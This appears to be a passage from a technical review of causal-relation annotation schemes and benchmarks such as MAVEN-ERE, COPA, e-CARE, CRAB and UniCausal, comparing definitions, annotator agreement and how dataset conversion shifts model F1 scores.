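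O'Gorman and colleagues did settle the events first, but agreement remained low. The F1 between annotators was 0.23 for "before/causes", 0.26 for "overlap/causes", 0.24 for "before/precondition" and 0.05 for "overlap/precondition". These scores also required agreement on timing, so they are not directly comparable with the estimate. When the researchers ignored the causal part of the labels, the F1 for all the "before" relations rose to 0.41. So annotators often agreed on the order of two events, but not on whether or how one brought about the other.

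The released labels in RED come from adjudication. Individual annotators matched them with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.62, depending on the label, so a model that scored 0.60 would do about as well as a trained person working alone.

### Scaling up to MAVEN-ERE

Wang and colleagues wanted a dataset large enough to train models on coreference, time, causation and sub-events together. They annotated 4,480 Wikipedia articles and adopted RED's two labels because crowd workers could apply them more easily than a scheme like BECauSE. CAUSE means that "the tail event is inevitable given the head event". PRECONDITION means that "the tail event would not have happened if the head event had not happened". These definitions omit RED's phrase "according to the writer", so they do not specify whether a disputed claim in an article counts.

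Two earlier stages reduced the number of event pairs that workers had to check for causal relations. Annotators first grouped the mentions that refer to the same event, so that later workers had to consider only one mention of each event. Others then placed the start and end of each event on a timeline, and a program used the timeline to work out the temporal relations. Only pairs labelled "before" or "overlap" went on to the causal stage. Three workers annotated each article independently, and the majority decided the final labels.

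This saves a lot of work, but errors in the timeline carry over to the causal links. Annotators put events they could not order on separate timelines. The researchers treated these events as having no temporal relation, which meant the events could not get a causal link either. Wang and colleagues note that such uncertainty is common with opinions, intentions and hypotheses. The corpus may therefore miss some of the reasons and aims that BECauSE labels as Motivation or Purpose.

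Workers could also skip links that follow from a chain, and a program added these afterwards. Wang and colleagues list three rules:

- CAUSE followed by CAUSE gives CAUSE.
- PRECONDITION followed by PRECONDITION gives PRECONDITION.
- CAUSE followed by PRECONDITION gives PRECONDITION.

The last rule does not follow from the definitions. Suppose a fire makes the evacuation of a building inevitable, and a burglary there would not have happened without the evacuation. The rule makes the fire a precondition of the burglary. But if a gas leak would have emptied the building that day anyway, the burglary could have happened without the fire. The second rule can also produce links that few people would accept, such as one from a robbery to a road closure several steps later. EventStoryLine does not infer links from chains, so it avoids these problems.

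MAVEN-ERE contains 57,992 causal links, 50 times as many as RED, and the average kappa between workers was about 0.70. This is higher than in CaTeRS, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because MAVEN-ERE's excludes temporal relations and comes from workers who chose from pairs filtered in earlier stages.

The balance between the two labels also changed:

| Corpus | Documents | Causes | Preconditions | Share that are preconditions |
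|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED pilot | 10 | 50 | 64 | 56% |
| RED | 95 | 481 | 666 | 58% |
| MAVEN-ERE | 4,480 | 10,617 | 47,375 | 82% |

The chain rules explain little of this increase. About 24% of the causal links in MAVEN-ERE follow from others, and even if all of these were preconditions, preconditions would still make up 76% of the remaining links. The increase may come from the subject matter, since many of the articles describe battles and other long events in which few single steps make the outcome inevitable. The crowd workers may also have taken "inevitable" more literally than RED's trained annotators did.

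The difference between a cause and a precondition matters if researchers merge the two labels and ask only whether one event caused another. Four out of five "causal" pairs in MAVEN-ERE would then be preconditions. A battle might not have happened if an army had not crossed a river, but many people would deny that the crossing caused the battle. A model that also denied it would be marked wrong for using "cause" in its ordinary sense.

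## Causation as the more plausible choice: COPA and its successors

COPA (the Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a set of 1,000 short questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published it in 2011 as a test of commonsense reasoning. Its writers invented the events instead of labeling relations in a text, as annotators do for corpora such as Causal-TimeBank, and the answer key records which alternative people find more plausible. Three later tests also require models to weigh possible causes: e-CARE adds a written explanation to each question, CRAB uses graded scores, and SemEval-2026 Task 12 uses real events in the news.

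### What a COPA question asks

Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* includes an example with the premise that a man broke his toe. The two alternatives for the cause are that his sock got a hole in it and that he dropped a hammer on his foot.

Half of COPA's questions ask for the more plausible cause of an event. For "The man broke his toe", the answer is that he dropped a hammer on his foot, rather than that he got a hole in his sock. The other half ask for the more plausible effect. After "I tipped the bottle", the liquid is more likely to have poured out than to have frozen.

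No word such as "because" connects the premise to the answer, so a model cannot rely on a causal marker. The correct answer is only the more plausible cause, in this case the hammer rather than the hole in the sock. It does not imply that any of this happened, or even that dropped hammers are a common cause of broken toes. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, contrast this with tests of entailment, where the question is whether one sentence makes another necessarily true. In a typical COPA question, both alternatives are conceivable and neither follows necessarily from the premise.

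This affects how researchers should train models on COPA. The usual training method pushes a model's scores towards 0 or 1, as if one alternative were certain and the other impossible. In *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility*, Li, Chen and Van Durme (2019) improved results on COPA by requiring only that the right answer score higher than the wrong one by some margin.

Comparing alternatives also avoids a problem with CaTeRS, which sets no threshold for "most probably". One person may think a tipped bottle spills 60% of the time and another 90%, since some bottles have caps, but both will still choose "poured out" over "froze".

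### Writing and checking the questions

The writers took their topics from personal stories on blogs and from a Library of Congress list of subject headings for pictures. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) describes how they then wrote each question. The writer thought of two events with a clear causal relation, which became the premise and the right answer, and then added a wrong answer that was related to the premise in meaning or time but had no obvious causal relation to it.

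The wrong answer is the hardest part to write, because it should mislead programs that only look for words that often occur together. In one question, the premise is "The man fell unconscious", and the possible causes are that an assailant struck him on the head or took his wallet. Both fit a robbery, but the theft would more naturally come after he fell unconscious.

When two people answered all 1,000 questions, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.965, compared with 0.49 for relations in CaTeRS. They disagreed on 26 questions, which the researchers replaced with new ones that produced perfect agreement, so the high agreement is partly a result of selection. COPA covers causal knowledge that nearly everyone shares and leaves out cases where reasonable people disagree, such as whether a joke would embarrass someone.

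### Single words that gave answers away

Early programs did poorly on COPA. Most relied on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Goodwin, Rink and colleagues (2012), in *UTDHLT*, illustrate this with "The girl wanted to wear earrings". The program had to decide whether she then got her ears pierced or got a tattoo. In a large collection of news articles, "wear earrings" had a higher PMI with "pierced ears" (−10.9) than with "tattoo" (−12.8), so the program correctly chose the piercing. But PMI is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. The best early system, which Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011) describe in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, used PMI from blog stories and scored 65.4%, compared with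 50% for guessing.

By 2019, language models were doing much better on COPA, and *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) investigated why. Kavumba and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premises. It should have scored about 50%, as if guessing, but it averaged 59.6%.

Some of the clues were ordinary words. In 106 of the 500 training questions, "a" appeared in only one of the alternatives, and that alternative was correct 57.5% of the time. For "was", the figure was 62% of 55 such questions. The alternative containing "the" was wrong in 61% of 85 such questions.

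To remove these surface cues, Balanced COPA adds a mirrored version of each training question, with the same alternatives but a new premise that makes the previously wrong one correct. In the mirrored version of the question about the toe, the premise is "The man hid his feet", and the correct cause is the hole in his sock. Since each alternative is correct once and wrong once, a model can no longer find the answer from the wording of the alternatives alone.

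People scored 97% on Balanced COPA and 100% on the original. In one difficult pair, someone who receives "a package" in the mail becomes curious, while someone who receives "someone's package" takes it to the post office.

The researchers then divided the 500 original test questions into 190 "easy" ones, which RoBERTa had answered correctly in all three runs without seeing the premise, and 310 "hard" ones. They tested RoBERTa and an earlier model, BERT, after training each on the original or balanced questions:

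| Model | Training questions | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

BERT clearly relied on the cues, since its 12-point advantage on easy questions disappeared after balanced training, but it still scored well above chance without them. RoBERTa probably relied on the cues to a small extent, because its six-point gap was statistically significant and also disappeared after balanced training. Kavumba and colleagues, however, conclude that RoBERTa did not appear to rely on them.

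RoBERTa's improvement on hard questions may come from having more training data, since Balanced COPA has twice as many training questions as the original. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on only half of them, it scored 85.4% on hard questions, almost the same as when it was trained on the original COPA.

### Current models on COPA

COPA is now too easy to show differences between strong models. Roemmele and Gordon tested eleven open models on the standard 500 questions, after giving each four examples. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 97.6% (12 mistakes), and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 90.2%. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which models including DeepSeek, GPT and Claude were highly accurate on short questions of this kind.

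A model is unlikely to learn from four examples that "was" tends to indicate the right answer, so the word cues probably do not explain these scores. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the test questions have been online for years.

Roemmele and Gordon also asked the models to write their own questions. Llama 2 70B did best, but human judges accepted only 46% of its questions. Some of the questions had two equally good answers. In one, someone eats mouldy bread and either vomits or gets a stomach ache. The researchers had set the models to produce varied output, which may have increased the number of bad questions. Even so, a model can be very good at choosing between two alternatives without being able to write a pair in which one is clearly more plausible.

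### Causal knowledge or association

The strongest argument for COPA's format is that it directly tests everyday causal knowledge, which makes up much of what people mean by common sense. To answer, a model has to know, for example, that a falling hammer can break a toe and a hole in a sock cannot. It does not have to know whether a group of annotators counted "linked to" as causal or treated a purpose as a cause.

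The main objection is that a model could judge relative plausibility from association alone. Kavumba and colleagues write that COPA "can be largely solved with associative reasoning", citing systems based on pointwise mutual information (PMI). That overstates the evidence, because the best of these systems scored 71.4%, less than halfway from chance (50%) to a perfect score.

But modern language models learn richer associations than word pairs, including which events tend to follow which in stories. BERT scored up to 66.4% without any training on COPA, just by judging which sentence was more likely to come next. A far stronger model might choose the hammer because stories about dropped hammers often go on to mention injured feet.

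COPA's wrong answers are meant to separate association from causation, but many do so only weakly. One item asks why a man broke his toe and offers two answers: he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot. Few stories connect a hole in a sock with a broken toe, so association and causal knowledge both favour the hammer. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model knows what usually leads to what in everyday life, but much weaker evidence that it could work out what would have happened if the man had caught the hammer. Later tests address some of these problems. ExpliCa was designed to separate causal from temporal relations, and CausalProbe-2024 takes account of possible memorisation.

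COPA also cannot detect over-attribution, since one of the two alternatives is always right. A model that classified every alternative as causal could still get a perfect score if it ranked the alternatives correctly.

### e-CARE: adding an explanation

One way to look beyond association is to ask why a cause has its effect. *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) contains 21,324 questions in COPA's format, each paired with a general explanation. In one question, Tom holds a copper block and heats it over a fire. The right effect is that his fingers immediately feel burnt, and the wrong one is that the block stays the same. The explanation is "Copper is a good thermal conductor."

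The researchers took general statements from an existing collection of facts and asked annotators to write a cause and effect that each statement could explain. The annotators then wrote a wrong alternative as close as possible to the right one. A program replaced wrong alternatives that were easy to spot from superficial clues. After this step, models given only the alternatives scored no more than 56.4%.

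The explanation often states something that would count as an enabling condition in other schemes, such as copper's conductivity, which plays the same role as oxygen in a forest fire. Other questions concern people's reasons. In one, a doctor raises the lysozyme level of a patient with a bacterial infection because lysozyme destroys bacterial cell walls. Under BECauSE, this would count as Motivation if the text contained a causal marker.

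People answered 92% of a sample of 200 e-CARE questions correctly, with a kappa of 0.935. The best model in the original study, BERT, scored 75.4%. Zhao and colleagues cite e-CARE as an example of a task on which current models do well when the context is short.

Writing explanations was a harder test at the time. Human judges accepted 89.5% of the explanations in the dataset but only 20% of those GPT-2 wrote. One of GPT-2's explanations wrongly described vitamin C as an amino acid. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this result is weak evidence about current models, and Zhao and colleagues describe later GPT models as relatively strong at explaining causal relations.

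Even a correct explanation may come from association, since many texts mention that copper conducts heat. It would be better evidence if the model applied the principle to a new case, for example by predicting that Tom would be safer holding the block with a wooden handle, but the explanation task does not require this.

Du and colleagues also found that first training BERT on e-CARE raised its accuracy on COPA from 70.4% to 75.4%. Its F1 on links within sentences in EventStoryLine rose only from 0.665 to 0.681. The measures differ, but one would expect the smaller gain if plot links depend partly on annotation conventions that everyday causal knowledge does not cover.

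### CRAB: degrees of causation

Real events usually have several causes, and people may consider some more important than others. Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced yes-or-no labels with scores from 0 to 100 in *CRAB*. They collected 173 articles about 20 news stories, including Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. GPT-3 extracted the main events, and the researchers checked them and put them in order. For each of 2,730 pairs of events, seven online workers then rated how strongly one had caused the other. In 2,370 of these pairs, the events came from different articles.

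A rating can depend on what else the worker knows. A worker may consider one event the main reason that Twitter lost users, then lower that event's rating after learning about another possible reason. Recording this change requires a score rather than a yes-or-no label.

The researchers divided the scores into four classes and described these to the models they tested:

| Score | Description | Share of pairs |
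|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | Definitely causally related | 26.7% |
| 50–80 | Might be slightly causally related | 25.5% |
| 20–50 | A little causal connection | 35.9% |
| 0–20 | Independent events | 11.9% |

These descriptions mix certainty ("definitely", "might") with strength ("slightly", "a little"). It is therefore unclear how a model should score an event that certainly made a small contribution, or one that may have been decisive.

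The workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can treat near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.28. The average of seven ratings is more reliable than a single rating, and the standard formula for averaged ratings suggests a reliability of about 0.73. Three experts also reviewed the most doubtful 27% of pairs and reached an alpha of 0.70. But they had seen the workers' average and were choosing between neighbouring classes, so their agreement was not fully independent.

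GPT-4 had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.74 on yes-or-no questions, but only 0.46 when choosing among the four classes. Its errors tended to overstate the strength of the causal relation.

In another task, GPT-4 had to choose which of four events had contributed most to an outcome. It scored 0.67 when the correct cause and the outcome came from the same article and 0.43 when they came from different ones. This may be because journalists often state causal relations explicitly within an article. GPT-4 also did better on events from before 2022 (0.63) than on later ones (0.45), which suggests that its answers partly depended on information memorized during training.

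The 2025 evaluation that Zhao and colleagues cite found that newer models also did much worse on CRAB than on short questions. They attribute this to long contexts and to events with several causes of different strengths. The workers' disagreement may be another reason, since one careful person would also often differ from their average.

Some researchers turn the scores back into yes-or-no labels. *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) counts pairs that score above 50 as causal and all others as non-causal, then adds the causal pairs with cause and effect swapped as more non-causal examples. The cutoff puts "might be slightly" in the same category as "definitely". It also separates a pair that scores 51 from one that scores 49, although different workers could easily have ranked them the other way around.

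### SemEval-2026 Task 12: the direct cause of a real event

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines COPA's multiple-choice format with CRAB's real events. It has 2,831 questions about 60 news topics from 2016 to 2025. For each topic, a system gets about 20 documents, some of them irrelevant on purpose. Together they average 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The system has to choose the most plausible direct cause of an event from four options. Sometimes several options are right, and sometimes the right answer is that none of the others is a cause.

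A direct cause triggers the event, whereas a background factor only helps make it possible. If a region floods, heavy rain is a direct cause and global warming is a background factor. On Lewis's account, warming could also be a cause if the flood would not have happened without it.

Which cause is the most direct also depends on the options. One question asks why videos of an assassination circulated on social media, and the right answer is that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe. Someone filming the shooting would be a more direct cause, but that is not an option. The wrong options include the suspect's arrest and the fact that the gun was handmade.

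The scoring discourages systems from choosing too many options. A system gets 1 point for choosing all the right options and no others, 0.5 for choosing only some of them and no wrong ones, and 0 if it includes any wrong option. If B and C are right, answering "B" earns half a point, but answering "B, C, D" earns nothing. About 44% of the training and development questions have more than one right answer. Choosing one option at random would score about 0.27 on them.

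In a trial with 200 questions, GPT-4 scored 0.69 with the full documents and 0.70 with summaries. The best of the 19 systems in the final ranking scored 0.95. It searched the documents for evidence, used a language model to reason about it, and then corrected inconsistent answers. A team that only fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the training questions scored 0.88.

A score of 0.95 is surprisingly high, given that the three annotators reached an alpha of only 0.51. They rated each relation as absent, moderate or strong. The researchers discarded pairs on which all three disagreed, so the final questions may be clearer than one would expect from the alpha. Systems could also learn the annotators' idea of a direct cause from 1,819 training questions, which would help explain why simple fine-tuning worked so well.

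GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude also helped build the test by scoring each possible causal relation before the annotators began. The researchers used events with low scores as wrong options. Other language models may easily reject these options because they make similar judgements, whether or not those judgements are correct.

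## How one text yields different answer keys and different scores

A short invented passage shows how far the schemes disagree:

"Heavy rain fell overnight. The river rose and flooded the school. Classes were cancelled because of the flood. After the cancellation, parents stayed home."

It describes five events: the rain, the river's rise, the flood, the cancellation and the parents staying home. These form ten pairs. Most readers would probably say that each event led to the next.

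### One passage, four answer keys

The labels in the table are based on each scheme's published guidelines; no annotation team has labelled this passage. A question mark indicates a label on which trained annotators could reasonably disagree.

| Link | Causal-TimeBank | BECauSE 2.0 | CaTeRS | EventStoryLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain → rose | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| rose → flooded | No? | No? | Yes | Yes |
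| flooded → cancelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cancelled → stayed | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| rain → flooded | No | No | No? | Yes? |
| flooded → stayed | No | No | No | Yes? |
| The other four pairs | No | No | No | No? |
| **Links in the key** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **6** |

"Because of" is the only marker in the passage that satisfies the Causal-TimeBank guidelines of Mirza and colleagues. Mirza's later version of the guidelines could also allow "and" to mark a causal link from the river's rise to the flood.

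In BECauSE 2.0, "after" can also count as causal if the sentence passes the counterfactual test that Dunietz and colleagues adopted. The parents would probably have been less likely to stay home if classes had gone ahead, but only if they stayed to look after their children, which the passage doesn't mention.

CaTeRS annotators look for commonsense relations across the whole story, so they would probably link the full chain. They might disagree about whether a link is "causes" or "enables", but both are causal labels. EventStoryLine annotators ask what explains each event. Heavy rain explains a flood well even if the text also mentions the river, and the flood helps explain why parents were at home. An annotator who thought the rain also explained the cancellation would add a seventh link.

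### Scoring the same answers on each key

Suppose one system links each event to the next, which gives the chain of four. Another links only the two events joined by "because of". F1 for each can be worked out directly from the number of links:

F1 = 2 × correct links / (links predicted + links in the key)

| Answer key | Chain system | "Because of" system |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank (1 link) | 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.40 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.00 |
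| BECauSE 2.0 (2 links) | 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 |
| CaTeRS (4 links) | 2 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1.00 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.40 |
| EventStoryLine (6 links) | 2 × 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.80 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.29 |

Each system's answers are the same in every row, but its score is perfect on one key and 0.40 on another. A researcher who tested only on Causal-TimeBank would conclude that the "because of" system was far better, and one who tested only on CaTeRS would conclude the opposite.

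A single doubtful call can also matter. If Causal-TimeBank annotators accepted "and", the key would have two links and both systems would score 0.67.

MAVEN-ERE's chain rules would produce an even larger key. If its workers gave all four links in the chain the same label, the program would fill in the other six pairs, and all ten would be causal. The chain system would then score 0.57 and the "because of" system 0.18. A system that marked every earlier event as a cause of every later one would score 1.00 on this key but only 0.18 on the Causal-TimeBank key.

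Researchers also have to decide whether to count events or mentions of them. The passage mentions the flood twice ("flooded", "the flood") and the cancellation twice, so EventStoryLine's copying program would turn the six links into 13. If the "because of" system linked only the two event mentions in the sentence containing that phrase, its F1 would fall from 0.29 on the six-link key to 2/14, or 0.14, on the 13-link key.

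### Turning clauses into event pairs

Annotators for the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) link clauses and sentences, so it has no key of this kind. They would probably insert "so" or "as a result" between each sentence and the next, and choose the sense "result" each time. In version 3, they could also record an implied result between "rose" and "flooded the school". They would not label "because of the flood" as a separate relation, since "the flood" is a noun phrase.

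Anyone converting these labels to event pairs has to choose which event stands for each clause. The second sentence contains two, the rise and the flood. Three simple rules give three keys, assuming that annotators labelled all four relations as results:

| Conversion rule | Links | Chain system | "Because of" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first verb on each side | 4 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Use the last verb on each side | 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
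| Pair every event on one side with every event on the other | 7 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Under the first-verb rule, the cause of the cancellation is the river's rise, not the flood. The "because of" system therefore scores zero, even though the passage explicitly states its answer.

Tan and colleagues avoid this choice in UniCausal, their collection of six corpora, by keeping whole clauses as the two sides of a PDTB pair. They still have to decide which senses are causal, and they accept causes, purposes and conditions but treat the belief and speech-act senses as non-causal. For example, they treat as non-causal a sentence reporting that Kellogg suspended work on a cereal plant, "indicating a pessimistic outlook". The suspension is evidence of the outlook and did not cause it. But the outlook presumably caused the suspension, so it would be reasonable for a model to label the sentence causal.

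Some pairs also have two senses. A sample record from the Linguistic Data Consortium labels one relation as both a result and the manner of an action. When two examples from the same document share some text but have different labels, *The Causal News Corpus* drops the non-causal one.

### From links to yes-or-no tests

In most benchmarks, a model must decide whether a pair of events or a sentence is causal. Annotators rarely recorded pairs as non-causal, so researchers using Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine usually treat the pairs left unlinked as negative examples. In the Causal-TimeBank version of the flood passage, "rain" and "rose" would become a negative example only because no marker joins them.

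Negatives in other corpora mean something else. PDTB annotators gave most non-causal pairs another sense, such as contrast, so someone considered the relation between them. BECauSE 2.0 has labelled non-causal uses of connectives, but Tan and colleagues also count a sentence as non-causal if annotators marked an effect without a cause. BECauSE annotators had marked one such sentence, which mentions paying back "the resulting debt", as causal language. It became a negative only because the test requires both a cause and an effect.

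The choice of pairs also changes the score. If researchers keep only pairs within a sentence, as Webis does for EventStoryLine, the flood passage has three pairs instead of ten, and the EventStoryLine key shrinks from six links to three. The chain system's F1 then rises from 0.80 to 1.00, and the "because of" system's F1 rises from 0.29 to 0.50.

Converting datasets to a shared format usually merges causing, enabling and preventing into one label. Webis' *Causality Identification* keeps slightly more detail, with labels for no relation, causation and "countercausal" relations, such as "Sugar does not cause hyperactivity". It also includes COPA, listed as 2,000 items. COPA has 1,000 questions with two alternatives each, so every alternative has apparently become a separate item. If the wrong alternatives are labelled "no relation", the conversion turns a judgement that one alternative is less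 plausible than the other into a claim that there is no causal relation.

Answer keys often leave out the direction of causation too. Tan and colleagues judged that EventStoryLine does not mark which event is the cause, so they used it only to test whether models can detect that a text contains causation. A model that treated the cancellation as the cause of the flood would still be marked correct.

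Finally, conversion changes the share of positive examples, and F1 changes with it. Researchers have packaged the same Causal-TimeBank annotations in at least six ways:

| Version | Causal | Total | Share causal | F1 for always answering "causal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same or next sentence | 318 | 28,058 | 1.1% | 0.02 |
| Pairs in ERGO and DAPrompt | 318 | 7,608 | 4.2% | 0.08 |
| Pairs in UniCausal | 318 | 3,809 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
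| Short texts in UniCausal | 276 | 2,201 | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| Sentences in the Causal News Corpus experiments | 318 | 1,736 | 18.3% | 0.31 |
| The same, with most negatives removed | 318 | 636 | 50.0% | 0.67 |

An F1 of 0.30 would be impressive on the first version but worse than always giving the same answer on the fifth. EventStoryLine also varies by version. About 10% of the 54,326 event pairs listed on Caselli and Vossen's dataset page are causal, compared with 52% of the short texts in UniCausal's version.

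### Transfer to and from the Causal News Corpus

A model trained on one corpus should do well on another if both record the same relation. *The Causal News Corpus* tests this with its own 3,559 sentences from news about protests, 55% of them causal. Its annotators took their causal senses from PDTB version 3 and their five tests from BECauSE 2.0, but accepted noun phrases as causes and effects. They labelled "The strike will continue till our demands are conceded" as causal, but rejected a sentence about a man who was chased by a group and hacked to death because it failed the "why" and counterfactual tests.

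In the flood passage, they would label the sentence with "because of" as causal, and probably also the sentences just before and after it. They would label the sentence about rain as non-causal because the rain's effect is in the next sentence.

The researchers trained BERT on each corpus and tested it on 311 sentences from the Causal News Corpus:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
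| Causal News Corpus | 78.0% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| PDTB | 81.3% | 42.1% | 55.4% |
| PDTB, equal numbers of causal and non-causal examples | 77.6% | 55.1% | 64.5% |
| Causal-TimeBank | 80.6% | 16.5% | 27.4% |
| Causal-TimeBank, equal numbers | 75.4% | 55.7% | 64.1% |
| None (always "causal") | 56.6% | 100% | 72.3% |

Removing most of the negatives from Causal-TimeBank raised F1 from 27% to 64% without changing any causal labels, so more than two-thirds of the original gap between 81% and 27% came from the mix of examples. The model had learned that causation is rare and seldom predicted "causal". Because the mix affects F1 this much, the remaining gap between 81% and about 64% may not measure only the difference between the definitions.

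Even the better transferred models had a lower F1 than a constant answer of "causal", but they had learned something, since their accuracy was about 65%, compared with 57% for the constant answer. Most sentences they labeled causal were also causal under the new guidelines, and their precision was close to that of the model trained on the target corpus. However, they missed nearly half of the causal sentences. This pattern fits narrower definitions of causation in their training corpora, though differences in genre could also have made the models miss some relations.

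Transfer in the other direction was uneven. A model trained on the Causal News Corpus scored 80.7% on the balanced version of Causal-TimeBank, close to the 83.4% that BERT reached when trained on Causal-TimeBank itself. On PDTB it scored only 58.4%, compared with 74.5% for BERT trained on PDTB. A model that has learned a broad definition of causality should recognise most causation with an explicit marker, which may explain the Causal-TimeBank score. The PDTB score is harder to explain by a difference in definitions, because the Causal News Corpus took its causal senses from PDTB.

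Surface features may have helped models on Causal-TimeBank. All its non-causal examples were single sentences, while some causal ones spanned several, so a model could identify a few causal examples by length alone.

People found the Causal News Corpus guidelines hard to apply. Trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.35. In a separate trial, 44 online workers received the manual and labelled 50 sentences, with five workers on each. Their kappa was 0.02, and their majority answers had an F1 of 62% against the experts' labels. The experts had also disagreed on about half of these sentences, and nobody screened or trained the workers, so the result is better evidence that annotators need training than that ordinary people misunderstand causation. Still, a language model tested with only a short prompt has to infer conventions that people could not reliably apply from a manual.

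### Transfer across UniCausal

Tan and colleagues trained BERT on each of UniCausal's six corpora and tested it on all of them. One task was to decide whether a text of up to three sentences contains a causal relation. These are the F1 scores for four of the corpora, with a last row worked out from the sizes of the test sets:

| Trained on | Tested on BECauSE | Causal-TimeBank | EventStoryLine | PDTB |
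|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECauSE | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| EventStoryLine | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PDTB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| All six corpora | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| None (always "causal") | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The model trained on EventStoryLine scores high on BECauSE, despite how different the schemes are, because 41 of the 51 texts in the BECauSE test set are causal. Always answering "causal" there gives an F1 of 0.89, as the last row shows. The model trained on BECauSE learned little except to give that answer, and its F1 is within about two points of the constant answer's in every column. It found 98% of the causal texts in Causal-TimeBank, but only 14% of its "causal" answers there were right, barely more than the 13% of texts that are causal.

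The model trained on Causal-TimeBank found only 21% of the causal texts in EventStoryLine, but 92% of its "causal" labels were correct. The model trained on EventStoryLine found 93% of the causal texts in Causal-TimeBank, but only 18% of its "causal" labels were correct. We would expect this if EventStoryLine's plot links include most explicit causation and much else. But only 12% of the Causal-TimeBank training texts were causal, compared with 52% for EventStoryLine, which pushes the results in the same direction. We can't tell from this experiment how much each factor contributes.

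A model trained on all six corpora together scored 10 to 12 F1 points lower on BECauSE, Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine than a model trained on the target corpus alone. PDTB supplied about 72% of the combined training texts, so the combined model probably learned mainly PDTB's conventions for labeling causality.

In another task, the researchers marked two arguments in the text, and models had to classify whether one caused the other. The combined model did about as well as the specialised ones, with an F1 of 0.74 on Causal-TimeBank and 0.83 on PDTB. This is probably because the arguments are single words in Causal-TimeBank and whole clauses in PDTB, so the model can distinguish the corpora and learn a separate rule for each. If so, a combined model's high score would reflect several learned conventions rather than one general idea of causation.

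Tan and colleagues also added about 50,000 causal examples from CauseNet, a collection that a program extracted from the web using fixed patterns. F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.77 on Causal-TimeBank but fell slightly on BECauSE, PDTB and SemEval-2010 Task 8, a set of web sentences with labelled relations between nouns. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to Causal-TimeBank being rule-based. But UniCausal's 318 links match the hand-annotated corpus, not the 173 that Mirza's program produced. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* also wrongly describes Causal-TimeBank as rule-based. The three-point gain is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

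### Definition, genre and length

A model can fail on a new corpus because the annotators defined causation differently, the texts differ in kind, or the expected answers are longer or shorter. The transfer results reflect all three differences, but some comparisons help separate them.

Genre alone can't explain the worst results. Causal-TimeBank and PDTB both consist of news articles, some from the same *Wall Street Journal* collection. But the Causal-TimeBank model had an F1 of 0.07 on PDTB's marked pairs and found fewer than 4% of the causal ones. It scored 0.64 on SemEval-2010 Task 8, which uses web sentences such as "The front wheels are making a grinding noise". On Causal-TimeBank, the SemEval model scored 0.51 and the PDTB model scored 0.27. SemEval and Causal-TimeBank both mark short arguments, so argument format seems to matter more here than the source of the text.

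*PubMedCausal* supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained four versions of BERT on passages from medical abstracts and tested them on other corpora. On CRED, which also uses medical abstracts but covers only relations between genes and diseases, all four scored 0.08 to 0.16 lower than models trained on CRED itself. On AltLex, a corpus of Wikipedia sentences, all four scored 0.05 to 0.08 higher than models trained on AltLex. Changing the annotation scheme within one genre therefore hurt performance more than changing the genre. However, each result comes from a single training run, and PubMedCausal's much larger training set may explain the higher scores on AltLex.

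When a model has to mark the words that express a cause and its effect, the length of the phrases in the answer key has a large effect on its score. *An Empirical Study of Causal Relation Extraction Transfer* (Anuyah, Vanschaik and colleagues, 2025) compared six datasets for this task. Annotators marked about one word for each cause in SemEval and an average of 24 in FinCausal, a set of financial texts. If the key lists "water hammer pressure" as the cause and a model marks only "hammer", ordinary scoring counts two words as missed.

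The researchers therefore introduced a score that counts a phrase as correct if the model finds any word in it. For a model trained on CauseNet and tested on SemEval, this raised F1 from 67.4% to 83.4%, almost entirely because precision rose from 63% to 98%. Disagreements about where a phrase begins and ends had accounted for nearly half of the gap between the original F1 and a perfect score.

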